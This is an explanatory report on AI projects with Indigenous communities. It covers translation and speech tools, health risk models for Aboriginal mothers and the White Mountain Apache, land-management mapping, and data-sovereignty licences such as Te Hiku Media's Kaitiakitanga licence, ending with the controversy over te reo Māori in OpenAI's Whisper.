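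After four months, Tenondé Porã asked the team to suspend its activities. High-speed internet had reached the community only a year before the project, and people were still debating which websites and apps to allow. They worried about exposing their language and culture online and wanted time to decide whether and how to continue. The researchers assured the community that they had collected no language data during the workshops, and stopped work on the assistant. Of all the projects, this is the clearest case of a community saying no and a partner accepting it.

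The halt had limited reach because a community can close its school to researchers but cannot withdraw published texts, and the training sentences had come from published stories, schoolbooks and a dictionary. IBM's researchers had also gathered Bible translations in 39 Indigenous languages, about 188,000 verses, mainly from public websites. They call this material potentially "toxic" and hold that nobody should use it in a working product without the communities' explicit agreement, but they did use it for laboratory experiments. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) again used Guarani Mbya in research on translators. Tenondé Porã may not have objected, and it could not have decided for all the communities in Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina that speak the language.

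The team moved on to Nheengatu, a language with about 20,000 speakers, mostly in the Amazon. It chose Nheengatu partly because more public data existed, several peoples share the language, and Indigenous translators were already working on it. The first Nheengatu translation model produced text that was usable without editing 18 per cent of the time. After the researchers checked the training data by hand, removing about 6 per cent of the sentence pairs and correcting basic errors in roughly another 10 per cent, the share rose to 48 per cent. They had also cleaned the test sentences, which may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that careful checking by a few people can improve translation for a small language more than thousands of Bible verses can.

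By mid-2024 the team was starting to work with Indigenous students at the State University of Campinas and with the people who had translated Brazil's constitution into Nheengatu. It proposed to publish the code but leave the language data and the trained model under community control. It also proposed changing the order of work so that a community first uses a rough tool made from published material, then decides whether to contribute anything of its own. This lets people judge a tool before they consent, though the researchers had not yet shown that the approach works.

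### What a Namibian community said it had gained

Nearly all the evidence on the Australian, New Zealand and Brazilian projects comes from researchers, or from journalists quoting them. In Namibia, researchers have worked for years with ovaHimba and San communities on technology for safeguarding their heritage, and some have asked the communities what they thought they had gained. Kapuire, Winschiers-Theophilus and Blake (2015), in *An insider perspective on community gains*, gathered rural people's views over five years while the design project was still going on, which was better than asking afterwards, when people may have forgotten their early expectations. The researchers call their account subjective, and they were running the project, so it is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be.

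Another Namibian project tried to give a community more say over what a technology is for. Muashekele et al.'s *In Search of Alternatives* describes Chameleon Innovation, a digital game they designed with a rural San community. The game introduces players to new technologies and prompts them to come up with their own ideas. Speakers of Aboriginal English did not get this chance, because Google had already chosen speech recognition. But a game can only produce ideas. Whether the players gain any power depends on who will pay to build what they suggest and whether they can refuse what they dislike.

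### Participation-washing

Critics use "participation-washing" for projects that call themselves participatory but give the people involved little say or benefit. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, trace the warning to Mona Sloane and colleagues, who argued that AI researchers should examine every form of inclusion, including the kind that turns people into data points and gives them almost nothing back. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) warns that companies can co-opt participatory work and that including people is not the same as letting them participate. Several of its authors worked at Google or DeepMind. Ned Cooper also co-authored the Aboriginal English paper, which warns of participation-washing too.

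Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 people who organise participation in AI projects. Most had strong personal reasons for this work, and several wanted to let others decide what a model was for. They also acknowledged that their organisations had practical motives, such as improving a system's performance or making it easier to justify. They relied heavily on groups they already knew and found it harder to involve people who are affected by a system but do not use it. The study did not interview people who took part in the projects, so it cannot show whether they felt heard. According to *The Right to AI*, whether such projects shift power or uphold existing plans "remains contested".

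A fair test of co-creation is whether the community's answer changed something the partner would otherwise have done. In the Aboriginal English project, it did. Google's recordings exclude unstructured yarning, and the transcription rules follow speakers' own usage. The project is co-created on those points because the decisions were shared. On open release it is closer to consultation, and the community had no part in choosing the goal. "Participation-washing" seems too harsh a term for a project whose researchers have published this limit, but it would fit if Google presented the product as Indigenous-led.

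The Brazilian team passes the test at the school, where it stopped when the community asked. It passes less clearly in the laboratory, where communities had no comparable control over material that was already public. It is hard to call the Waikato voice washing, since a Māori researcher began it and has kept a finished product off the market until the iwi agree. Google may earn goodwill from its gift, but it has not claimed to be a participant. In Namibia, the record of people's views is evidence that the researchers took them seriously, but it is harder to tell how many of those views changed the design.

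Partners reply that communities get money, skills and tools they could not otherwise get. Keegan himself points out that big companies have billions of dollars and hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Google can put an improved recogniser into products that people already use, which a radio station cannot do. In Australia the project pays speakers and employs Indigenous people to design materials, write transcription rules and manage data, and these workers can use the skills in later projects. Some of the Guarani students became interested in learning to program.

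There is better evidence that these partnerships provided money and jobs than that they produced useful tools. Katipa, Eng and the Aboriginal staff had paid work, though the accounts do not give the sums. The Guarani assistant was never good enough to be much use, the Australian paper reports no working recogniser, and the Waikato voice works but had not reached the public by May 2026. Keegan was grateful for Google's help but still argues that Māori should build their own technology, because the world has some 8,000 languages and nobody cares about a language as much as its speakers do.

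Hutchinson and colleagues' subtler defence is that they did not want to force control on community partners, who are often short of money and already overburdened. Reviewing prompts, contracts and test results does take time that a language teacher or elder may not have. But any company could use the same argument to keep control for itself. The defence is more convincing if the partner first offers the community the decision, along with money to pay people for making it, and the community turns it down.

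## What has been tried in health care and land management?

Te Hiku Media's specialists could reject a faulty model by reading its transcripts, because a Māori speaker can see at once that "haka mua" is nonsense. Nobody can check a health prediction that way. A woman whose risk score is too low looks like any other patient until she becomes ill, and one whose score is too high may face questions she did not need or want. Mistakes in land management can also take time to discover, since a weed that a model overlooks may spread for a season before anyone notices.

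### A screening programme for Aboriginal mothers

Until the 1970s, Australian governments systematically took Aboriginal children from their families. Aboriginal women still fear that honest answers to a midwife could lead to their children being taken, and some have told researchers that routine mental health screening makes them feel judged. In Western Australia, Elders, Aboriginal women, midwives and researchers designed an alternative called Baby Coming You Ready (BCYR). A mother uses an iPad with an Aboriginal voice-over to pick pictures that match her life. The pictures cover strengths as well as worries, and she decides which matter most.

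Some midwives in the pilot still relied on a single risk score. In *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to build a model that would show the reasons for a score. They used the answers of 288 mothers at six sites, who had all agreed in the app to share anonymised data for research. The model estimates whether a mother would score 12 or more out of 25 on a standard five-question test of distress.

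Each mother's record held 345 variables. A program ranked them by how well they predicted distress, and the BCYR research team and health practitioners cut the top 31 to 20. The prediction method, an Explainable Boosting Machine, then learns how much each answer should raise or lower the estimate:

Risk score = starting value + a contribution from each answer + contributions from some pairs of answers

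The software converts the total into a probability. Because the contributions stay separate, a prototype dashboard can show them as bars. For one mother whom the model rated low risk, sleeping well and hardly ever blaming herself lowered the score, while needing help with housing raised it. Across all the mothers, self-blame had the most influence, with an average weight of 0.70, followed by loneliness (0.44) and making the family proud (0.35). These weights reflect associations in the data, so they do not show that self-blame causes distress.

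Wang and colleagues want the midwife to go through the bars with the mother and ask whether they match her experience. This lets the mother, who knows the most, correct the model, much as language specialists correct a transcript. But most of the 20 selected answers are about worries, and only a few, such as "Strong Mum", describe strengths. If midwives came to look mainly at the model's list, a programme meant to cover the whole of a woman's life could become narrow again.

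### Invented mothers and real consent

The "generative" part of the model produces synthetic data rather than text, in this case records of mothers who do not exist. The best-performing generator, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each real record into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the record from them. It can then draw new numbers from the same range and turn them into plausible new records. Wang and colleagues added these to the training data and tested the predictions only on real mothers whose records the generator had not been trained on.

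Adding one synthetic record for every real one raised accuracy from 83.6 to 86.7 per cent, so the model classified about three more mothers in every hundred correctly. The area under the curve (AUC) barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.934. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mother in distress than to a randomly chosen mother who is not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The synthetic records therefore did not help the model rank mothers. They probably changed the score above which it classified a mother as in distress.

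Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. Without synthetic data, accuracy varied by about three points between random divisions of the mothers into training and test groups. Wang and colleagues also compared 120 combinations of generator, amount of synthetic data and prediction method, so the best one may have come out ahead partly by chance. A simpler generator made the same prediction method less accurate at every amount they tried. They also chose the 20 answers before dividing the mothers into groups, so data from the test mothers influenced the choice, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. The data did not record which site each mother attended, so nobody could check whether the model would work at a new clinic.

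Wang and colleagues argue that synthetic data cannot substitute for consent, data sovereignty or community control, even though a synthetic record does not belong to a real woman. They also argue that nobody should use it to get round restrictions on culturally sensitive data.

There are good reasons for that position, starting with the fact that a generator needs real answers to learn from, so the question of consent arises before it invents any records. It then reproduces patterns in the group, including how often loneliness goes with self-blame among Aboriginal mothers at these clinics. As with the San genomes, removing names leaves the conclusions about everyone else in the group in place. The patterns may also be wrong. If women who distrust clinics stayed out of the pilot, the invented records will lack their experiences too, and generating more records will only make the gap harder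 to see.

No clinic uses the model, and Wang and colleagues report no community decision on whether one should. A state Aboriginal health ethics committee approved the research. The screening programme is co-created, but the evidence for the model is weaker because the dashboard still needs design work led by Aboriginal people and testing in real care.

### The White Mountain Apache Tribe's own records

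The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona had collected data on suicidal behaviour for years before anyone proposed a model. After a cluster of youth suicides in 2001, the Tribal Council required first responders to report suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths to a tribal prevention programme, and in 2006 it extended the duty to everyone in the community, according to *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing a Community Suicide Database and Prevention Program*. Case managers from the programme, now called Celebrating Life, visit each person reported and help them find care. *Planning for implementation and sustainability of a community-based suicide surveillance system* reports that recorded attempts fell from 75 in 2007 to 35 in 2012, which the tribe achieved without an algorithm.

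As the programme became better known, it received more referrals than its staff could quickly follow up across a reservation of 2,600 square miles. In 2017 tribal partners asked their long-standing collaborators at Johns Hopkins University for help and obtained a tribal resolution to analyse the data. *Reaching those at highest risk for suicide* (Haroz, Walsh and colleagues) used the records of 2,390 people reported between 2006 and 2017, with 73 pieces of information on each. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science* (Haroz, Goklish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model predicted an attempt within 12 months with an AUC of 0.87. Staff had been relying on whether someone had attempted suicide before, which had an AUC of only 0.57.

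The case managers then helped to decide what the model should show them. For *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning* (2021), Haroz, Grubin and colleagues interviewed all nine case managers and supervisors at the Apache programme and two similar ones in the Navajo Nation. The interviewees thought of risk as either high or low, so the tool gives one of those two answers instead of a percentage. The team set the cut-off to keep false alarms rare, because staff would stop trusting a flag that was often wrong and could use their own judgement to catch people it missed. Te Hiku's rule for releasing a model was also a choice about which errors matter more, but here a missed case could mean a death.

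Programme leaders also made regular wellness checks mandatory for anyone with a high-risk flag. Some staff asked to see why the model had flagged a person, so they could compare the reasons with their own, but the data system could not show this. All nine staff members worked for Johns Hopkins, so their views are not a substitute for those of the people receiving the visits.

The model performed much worse in use than in development, where its AUC was 0.87. Haroz, Goklish and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Risk Identification for Suicide and Enhanced Care Model*, followed adults aged 25 and over whom the programme had identified as at risk. Among those referred before staff could see the alerts, the AUC was 0.65. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later test covered a wider range of suicidal behaviour, but the drop is large.

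The alerts seemed to change what staff did. Before they began, 1 of 35 high-risk people received a wellness check, compared with 11 of 22 afterwards. The odds of further suicidal behaviour among high-risk people were about nine times higher in the earlier period, but this estimate is based on 57 people and its statistical range runs from under 2 to 45. The alerts also started around the end of February 2020, just before the pandemic. Since the programme learns of incidents from the community, lockdowns could have reduced both the number of incidents and the number reported.

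### Why general risk models can fail Indigenous patients

A model already built by a large hospital system might have saved the tribe effort but been less accurate for its members. Yates Coley and colleagues at the health organisation Kaiser Permanente used data from nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits in seven US health systems to train two models to predict suicide within 90 days. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.83 and 0.81 for White patients, against 0.60 and 0.64 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

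Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that, for one of the models, the 5 per cent of visits with the highest scores included nearly half of the suicides among White patients, but only about 7 per cent of those among American Indian, Alaska Native and Black patients. A hospital that offered extra help only to the top 5 per cent would have missed most of the American Indian, Alaska Native and Black patients who died by suicide.

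Coley's team suggested several causes. People who struggle to get mental health care leave fewer records for a model to learn from. When they do get care, clinicians are less likely to diagnose them, so a missing diagnosis is less informative than it appears. Coroners may also record some suicides as accidents. The models were not in clinical use. A similar audit of the model for predicting suicide attempts that Kaiser Permanente used in Washington state found no racial gap.

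Another cause is that the same fact can predict an outcome differently in different populations, which statisticians call dataset shift. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two existing models on the records of 16,835 adults at a health facility serving the White Mountain Apache. Age and body mass index had been among the three most useful predictors in one of the models, from Vanderbilt University. In the new population they ranked 12th and 810th. Suicide among American Indians is more concentrated in younger people, so a relationship between age and risk learned elsewhere will mislead. The Vanderbilt model's AUC for attempts within 90 days was 0.68, hardly better than the 0.66 of existing screening.

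The other model, from a research network of US health systems, scored 0.81 even though American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for only 1.1 per cent of visits in its original test data. Haroz and colleagues had expected both models to fail. They suspect that the successful one transferred better because its designers chose a smaller number of predictors based on what was known about suicide, while Vanderbilt's relied on counts of billing and administrative codes, which depend on each hospital's record-keeping.

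Even the better model needed recalibration. A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities, for example by overestimating everyone's risk. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities to local data, both models were well calibrated, but the adjustment did not improve how Vanderbilt's model ranked patients.

Local data may still be incomplete. Valentín Quiroz de la Sierra (2026), in *A Guide to Constructing Indigenous Statistical Spaces for Prevention Science Research*, argues that medical records omit much of what protects Indigenous people, including cultural identity, ties between generations and traditional healing. A model trained on such records can learn only the medical view of risk, however many Indigenous patients they cover. The argument is reasonable, but the network's model shows that purely medical predictions can still be useful. It is unclear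 whether adding cultural information would improve them, and a community may not want to share that information to find out.

### A local model and its false alarms

The Johns Hopkins team next trained a model on records from a single facility of the Indian Health Service, the US federal agency that provides health care to members of recognised tribes. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with four screening questions that staff ask in the emergency department. Of the 26,896 visits studied, 102 came within 90 days before a suicide attempt or death.

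The table gives approximate counts, worked out from the rates they report.

| What raises a flag | Visits flagged | Found, out of 102 | Share of flags followed by an attempt or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening questions | 820 | 18 | 2.2% |
| Model score in the top 5 per cent | 1,250 | 44 | 3.5% |
| Model score in the top 25 per cent | 6,750 | 80 | 1.2% |
| Top 25 per cent or a positive screen | 7,000 | 81 | 1.2% |
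| Top 5 per cent and a positive screen | 250 | 13 | 5.0% |

The model identifies many more of the visits that precede a suicide attempt or death than screening does, but even at its most selective setting, 19 of every 20 visits it flags are false alarms. This is mostly because only about 4 visits in 1,000 precede an attempt or death, so a small error rate among the other 996 produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. The comparison slightly favours the model because its inputs include earlier screening results.

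Requiring both a high model score and a positive screen gives the most reliable flags but misses nearly nine in ten cases. It would also mean screening only the patients the model flagged, and Goklish and colleagues consider it unethical to withhold screening from the rest. They prefer to keep screening everyone and use the model to catch patients whom screening misses. More than a third of emergency visits had no recorded screening, and no one who died had screened positive at a visit in the previous 90 days.

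How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. A phone call or home visit is a small burden on the patient and may help with other problems, but involuntary admission to hospital is a much greater one. The model does not determine which response follows, so a community that approves a threshold for flagging patients also needs a say in the response.

Tribal authorities approved both studies of medical records, but the review boards waived individual consent from patients. The San genome study had the opposite problem, with individual consent but no collective approval. None of these studies met the recommendation of the UN's Expert Mechanism to respect both kinds of consent. The waiver can be defended on practical grounds, because requiring consent would probably have excluded some of the people most at risk, whom the researchers could not reach. It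 is also easier to accept from a tribe's own elected council than from a university alone.

Native-RISE, a randomised trial of the whole system, is under way. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Native-RISE (Risk Identification for Suicide and Enhanced Care)* lists a planned 1,687 adults at three clinics serving the White Mountain Apache and the Navajo Nation. Health workers are told about a patient's risk in every group, but case managers see the algorithm's rating in only some groups, so the trial can separate the effect of the algorithm and its follow-up from the effect of a simple warning. BiotechHunter's page of the same title dates the trial from December 2024 to December 2028. Until then, the evidence that the model prevents suicidal behaviour consists mainly of the small before-and-after comparison.

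The Apache project gave the community more power than the other health project did. Tribal partners asked for the tool, the data for the first model came from a system the tribe had created by law, and the tribe reviews and approves the papers. Johns Hopkins built the model and employs the case managers, so the project is better described as co-created than community-led.

### Geese and weeds in Kakadu

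Kakadu National Park, in Australia's Northern Territory, lies largely on Aboriginal land. The Traditional Owners, who call themselves Bininj in the north of the park and Mungguy in the south, manage it jointly with the federal government and hold the majority on its board. Bininj could already see that para grass, which pastoralists had introduced as cattle feed, was choking the floodplains and crowding out the native plants that magpie geese eat. In the Healthy Country AI project, they worked on this problem with Microsoft, university researchers and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

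Rangers flew drones over selected wetlands, and image-recognition software sorted the pictures by what they showed, such as para grass (a weed), native vegetation or geese. Sorting them would take a person many hours. A dashboard of the results helped rangers see where para grass remained and where treatment had worked.

Bininj influenced the project most by making geese the measure of success. Geese are food, and they are also a sign that Country, meaning the land together with the people and obligations tied to it, is in good health. Clearing para grass from a floodplain would therefore have counted as a failure if there were no geese, whereas an ecologist might have measured only the area of weed removed. Choosing the test sentences in a speech project similarly determines what the software is for.

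The partners reported that geese returned in large numbers to one floodplain, Nardab, after rangers sprayed the grass. This is weak evidence that the software helped, because the spraying itself killed the grass and goose numbers also rise and fall with the rains. Isolating the AI's contribution would require comparing similar wetlands where rangers worked with and without the dashboard.

### Mapping plants for the Amah Mutsun

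The Amah Mutsun Tribal Band descends from people whom Spanish missionaries took into two missions on the central California coast. The Band has no reservation, and the US government does not recognise it as a tribe. Its members rely on a land trust and on agreements with landowners to gather and tend the plants their ancestors used. Annalise Taylor, Alexii Sigona (a member of the Band) and Maggi Kelly of the University of California, Berkeley, modelled where the Band's priority plants are likely to grow.

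A species distribution model, the usual tool for this, starts from places where people have already recorded a plant. It scores the rest of the map by how closely the climate, soil and terrain match those places. The result shows where the plant could grow, so someone still has to go and check whether it does. The records also cluster along roads and trails, where botanists walk, so a model can score places as suitable because they are easy to reach.

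Such a map can help a people with little land of their own decide which landowner to approach first or where to replant, but they still need the landowner's permission to enter. The Band therefore has less control over the outcome than Bininj, who have a majority on the board that runs the park.

### How health and land differ from language

Te Hiku could fill a gap in its data by holding a contest, but a suicide prevention programme cannot set out to collect more examples of suicidal behaviour, and the better it works, the fewer it has. If case managers reach flagged people and help them, fewer go on to harm themselves, and the flags begin to look like mistakes in the data. Haroz and colleagues plan to review the performance of Native-RISE twice a year, with community advisers helping to decide when it needs adjustment.

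Pooling data from several peoples would produce a larger dataset, but each people would have to agree, and pooling might erase the differences that make a local model worth having. Wang and colleagues point out that a small dataset may reflect a distinct community, so its size is not only a technical defect. But with data from 288 mothers, they could not check whether the model worked as well for younger women or women in more remote areas as for the rest.

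Unlike speech recognisers, clinical tools are also subject to outside rules. Ethics committees reviewed the health research, and the trial register classes the Native-RISE algorithm and its follow-up as a device. But official approval does not guarantee that a tool suits an Indigenous population. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to screen at-risk patients with evidence-based tools. According to Goklish and colleagues, nobody has validated the four screening questions among American Indians and Alaska Natives, and the questions missed more than four in five cases in their study.

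Location data is more sensitive than most text. Commercial collectors can use a precise map of a medicinal plant to find and dig it up, and a drone image may show a burial ground or a ceremonial site. Health researchers deal with a similar problem by leaving out small numbers. Goklish and colleagues, for instance, omitted patient statistics for groups of fewer than five. Mapmakers can similarly blur locations, but a blurred map is much less useful to gatherers. The better solution is probably two maps, a detailed one that the community keeps and a coarse one for everybody else.

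Unlike a transcript, which is useful as soon as someone can read it, a risk score or a weed map helps only if somebody acts on it. Rangers need boats, herbicide and wages to clear weeds. Case managers on the Apache reservation told Haroz and colleagues about homes without reliable addresses and long drives to see people who were out. Even after the alerts began and wellness checks became mandatory, half of the people flagged as high risk did not receive a check.

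## Can a community keep control of its data and models?

A people that publishes a coarse map of its medicinal plants can keep the detailed map private only if it can stop others from copying it. Communities that hold recordings or speech models have the same problem. They can keep the files on machines they control, offer a model only as an online service, set licence terms, attach labels, or demand that others delete what they took. Only the first two physically hinder copying, while the others depend on goodwill, a contract or a court.

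### Where the files are

Mahelona advises Indigenous groups to store recordings in a paid cloud service or, where practical, on local machines, and to avoid free platforms such as YouTube and SoundCloud. Paying customers normally keep all rights to their files, unlike users of the free platforms that Te Hiku turned down. Mahelona also advises against storing data at universities unless Indigenous representatives hold the keys to the database and oversee access.

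The storage options Mahelona lists include Amazon's service, so the storage a community uses can still belong to someone else. A US court can order an American company to hand over data even if its servers are abroad. First Nations that take the possession principle in OCAP literally would want the machines on their own premises, or at least under their own control.

Whoever hosts the material also decides what stays online. Te Hiku complains in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that Facebook's software may cut off a live stream containing copyrighted music even when the radio station has a licence to stream it. This was one reason Te Hiku built its own platforms. In its Whare Kōrero app, released in 2021, each iwi station controls its own content and who can access it.

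*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes an app from the Māori company Āhau that families use to record *whakapapa* (genealogy), which many Māori regard as sacred. The app encrypts the records on the family's own devices or on a computer run by the kin group. Āhau keeps no copy, so nobody can buy or steal the records from the company, but families have to look after their own backups.

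Secure storage protects the database behind a website but not what the website displays. A program can look up every word in an online dictionary and save every entry. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), an article about a digital archive of Indigenous languages, describes extraction for large language models as a problem for all digital archives. An archive can require a login, but then learners have to request access before they can look up a word.

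### A service instead of a download

Te Hiku offers its speech technology to other developers through the Papa Reo API (application programming interface). A developer's software can send a recording to the service and get back a transcript without receiving the model. The provider can see who is using the service and end their access, which it could not do with a model they had downloaded.

Users can still keep what the service returns. Someone could send it a thousand hours of Māori radio, save the transcripts and train a rival model on them, which developers call distillation. Limits on how much each user can send will slow this down, but the provider mainly relies on a contract that forbids it.

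A service also requires users to hand over their recordings, which is awkward for an organisation that promises to protect people's data. Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, instead runs the speech tools on the user's phone, and Te Hiku receives a recording only if the user chooses to share it. But this puts a copy of the model on every user's phone, where a skilled programmer might be able to extract it. Te Hiku accepted that risk to protect its users' privacy.

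### The Kaitiakitanga licence, clause by clause

Te Hiku Media has written a general Kaitiakitanga licence and versions for particular tools, including the API, Rongo and the transcription website Kaituhi. In the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, the station describes itself as the guardian of the API and of the data and models behind it, whereas an ordinary licence starts with an owner who permits certain uses. The station commits to managing them under *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols) and returning any benefit to the people the data came from. Te Taka Keegan's talks with three iwi about the Waikato-Maniapoto voice are based on the same idea of guardianship.

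Courts are more used to owners and contracts than to guardians, so the licence probably needs support from ordinary law. Te Hiku has provided some by claiming copyright in the licence's wording, which nobody may reuse without its approval, and by requiring anyone who wants access to the API to sign a legally binding agreement.

The API licence permits uses that fit tikanga and Māori values, which gives the station wide discretion. According to Kukutai, users may not use the API for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori corpora (collections of language data) or to mine Māori data. They also may not do anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. This last ban lets Te Hiku object to uses nobody has thought of yet, but a court might find it too vague to enforce.

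Under a separate clause, the person or group that submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its models. Under Rongo's licence, by contrast, users who share a recording make Te Hiku Media the guardian of that recording, the model's scores and their progress in the app. The station may then use this data for improving its models, for Māori-led research on pronunciation, and for other purposes that serve the language.

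Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, an iwi that uploads its own archive remains the guardian of that archive, but the licence also forbids any attempt to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. Read literally, the ban would prevent the iwi from training a model on the transcripts of its own elders without Te Hiku's permission. The ban is meant to stop distillation, and Te Hiku might well grant permission, but the iwi could not make that decision itself.

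Te Hiku Media, a small station, grants permission itself. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), it warns that it cannot answer every request and will prioritize Indigenous communities and those committed to supporting them. It also calls the document a "living license", which in the Kaituhi version will change "as we see fit". This lets Te Hiku respond to new threats, but gives a developer who builds a business on the API less certainty about future terms.

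With Te Hiku's permission, a New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab writes the terms into each image, report or video so that they stay with the file. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, has drafted five more licences based on Te Hiku's.

### Licences that return value to speakers

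Developers of African language data have written licences whose terms depend mainly on who the user is. Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, legal scholars in South Africa and Kenya, present one in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025). Their Nwulite Obodo Open Data License builds on Creative Commons, a family of standard open licences. Under it, users in the Global South receive the data on permissive terms, while users in high-income countries must give something back, according to Open Future's *NOODL*, a summary of a study of the licence.

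This approach treats a user's location as a measure of its power. A start-up in Nairobi and a laboratory in California can both download an open dataset, but only the laboratory has the computers to profit from it quickly. Location is a rough measure, though. Te Hiku, a small Māori station in a high-income country, would probably fall into the same group as the laboratory.

CIPIT's *NOODL*, a page from a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, reports that Maseno University adopted the licence in 2025 for datasets in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, uses it too. The Mafoko team put the collection on GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face, three public file-sharing sites, where African researchers can easily obtain it. A company anywhere can download it just as easily, and will pay only if it respects the terms or fears a lawsuit. Tarkowski's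 *NOODL* (2026), the full study commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, calls the licence an experiment.

The Esethu licence raises money more directly. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues wrote it for a set of recordings in which eight South Africans read from a government magazine in isiXhosa (*The Esethu Framework*, 2025). Researchers and African companies may use the recordings for free. Other companies pay a fee, which must go towards creating more isiXhosa data through a local partner. Speakers benefit mainly through paid work on new recordings.

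Rajab and colleagues project that such fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly fees that start at 1 per cent of the cost of the first dataset and grow by 20 per cent each quarter, which does not produce that result:

Fees in one year = 3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73) ≈ 16 per cent of the original cost

At the original cost per hour, that would pay for fewer than two more hours. Even if the fees grew by 20 per cent every month, they would pay for about four. Reinvesting fees is sensible, but on these assumptions a community would still need grants to build a large dataset.

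| | Kaitiakitanga (API) | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What access depends on | The purpose, as Te Hiku judges it | The user's location and economic position | Whether the use is commercial and the company African |
| Who can use it on open terms | Nobody, since every user signs an agreement | Users in developing countries | Researchers and African companies |
| What other users owe | Not applicable | Some benefit in return | A fee |
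| Where the benefit goes | To the people the data came from | To local communities | To new recordings in the same language |

The two African licences return value to speakers more reliably than they give them a say in how their data is used. Under the terms that Rajab and colleagues describe, an African company could use the isiXhosa recordings to monitor call-centre workers without asking anyone. Te Hiku bars surveillance by any user, but it has to judge requests one at a time.

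### Labels and the provenance standard

Many collections are in museums, libraries and databases that a community does not run, so it cannot set the licence. Local Contexts, an organisation that began in the United States, offers digital Traditional Knowledge labels for these cases. A community can attach them to cultural material to show where it came from and how the community wants people to treat it. According to Kukutai, the Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have labelled wax cylinder recordings of their tribe made in 1890 and held by the Library of Congress.

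Māori and US-based researchers designed ten similar labels for biological and genetic data. One shows that a community has set conditions for consent, another that it is open to commercial proposals, and a third that several communities have rights in the same material. Three iwi have applied labels to a national database of New Zealand plants, fungi and microbes. Another iwi has labelled samples, collected by a commercial laboratory, of DNA that organisms shed into the environment.

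IEEE 2890-2025 is a broader guide to describing and recording the provenance, or origin, of data about Indigenous peoples and their cultures, lands and knowledge. The IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, published it as a "recommended practice", a category for preferred procedures rather than mandatory requirements. Indigenous people led the work at every stage, and the document is free to read, according to the Indigenous Data Alliance's webinar *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026).

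Labels and provenance records are written for people who want to do the right thing, such as an archivist deciding whether to lend a recording or a researcher wondering whom to ask. They would also make it harder for a company to claim ignorance. But they do not stop scrapers, which are programs that copy material from websites in bulk. A scraper may take the sound file and leave behind the catalogue page that carries the label. Even if the scraper copies a Traditional Knowledge label too, the label is not legally enforceable, as Kukutai notes.

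### How te reo Māori came to be in Whisper

On 21 September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, published by the Thomson Reuters Foundation's Context, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That was 0.2 per cent of the total, but about three and a half times as much as Te Hiku had used for its first model. OpenAI published the models but kept the training data private, so Te Hiku cannot tell whether the 1,381 hours include its own broadcasts. The controls Te Hiku had built gave it no say in what OpenAI used.

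The station's staff responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, picked out their main questions: where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build a model from the data and release that model to everyone. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment.

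According to Best of AI's summary, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Te Hiku also tested Whisper by training it further on te reo Māori and New Zealand English. This greatly reduced the error rate, but the station said it would not use such a model in a finished product because of the ethical implications and the potential harm to Indigenous languages. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain that data sovereignty obliged them to use recordings collected with proper permission, so they trained the station's own recogniser from scratch. Its network has 120 million adjustable numbers, compared with 1,550 million in the largest Whisper models.

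Peter-Lucas Jones told Context that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He argued that Māori should decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, speaks their language. Refusing those offers kept the station's best recordings out of commercial products, but it could not stop companies from including the language in them.

In a case similar to Whisper, Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada from recordings it scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a provider of recorded Bibles, according to the First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), a First Nations-run body in British Columbia. The Council says this apparently broke the provider's terms, and that Meta released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. It also says open licences make the harm worse, because they let anyone reuse what a company took without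 consent.

### What copyright leaves out

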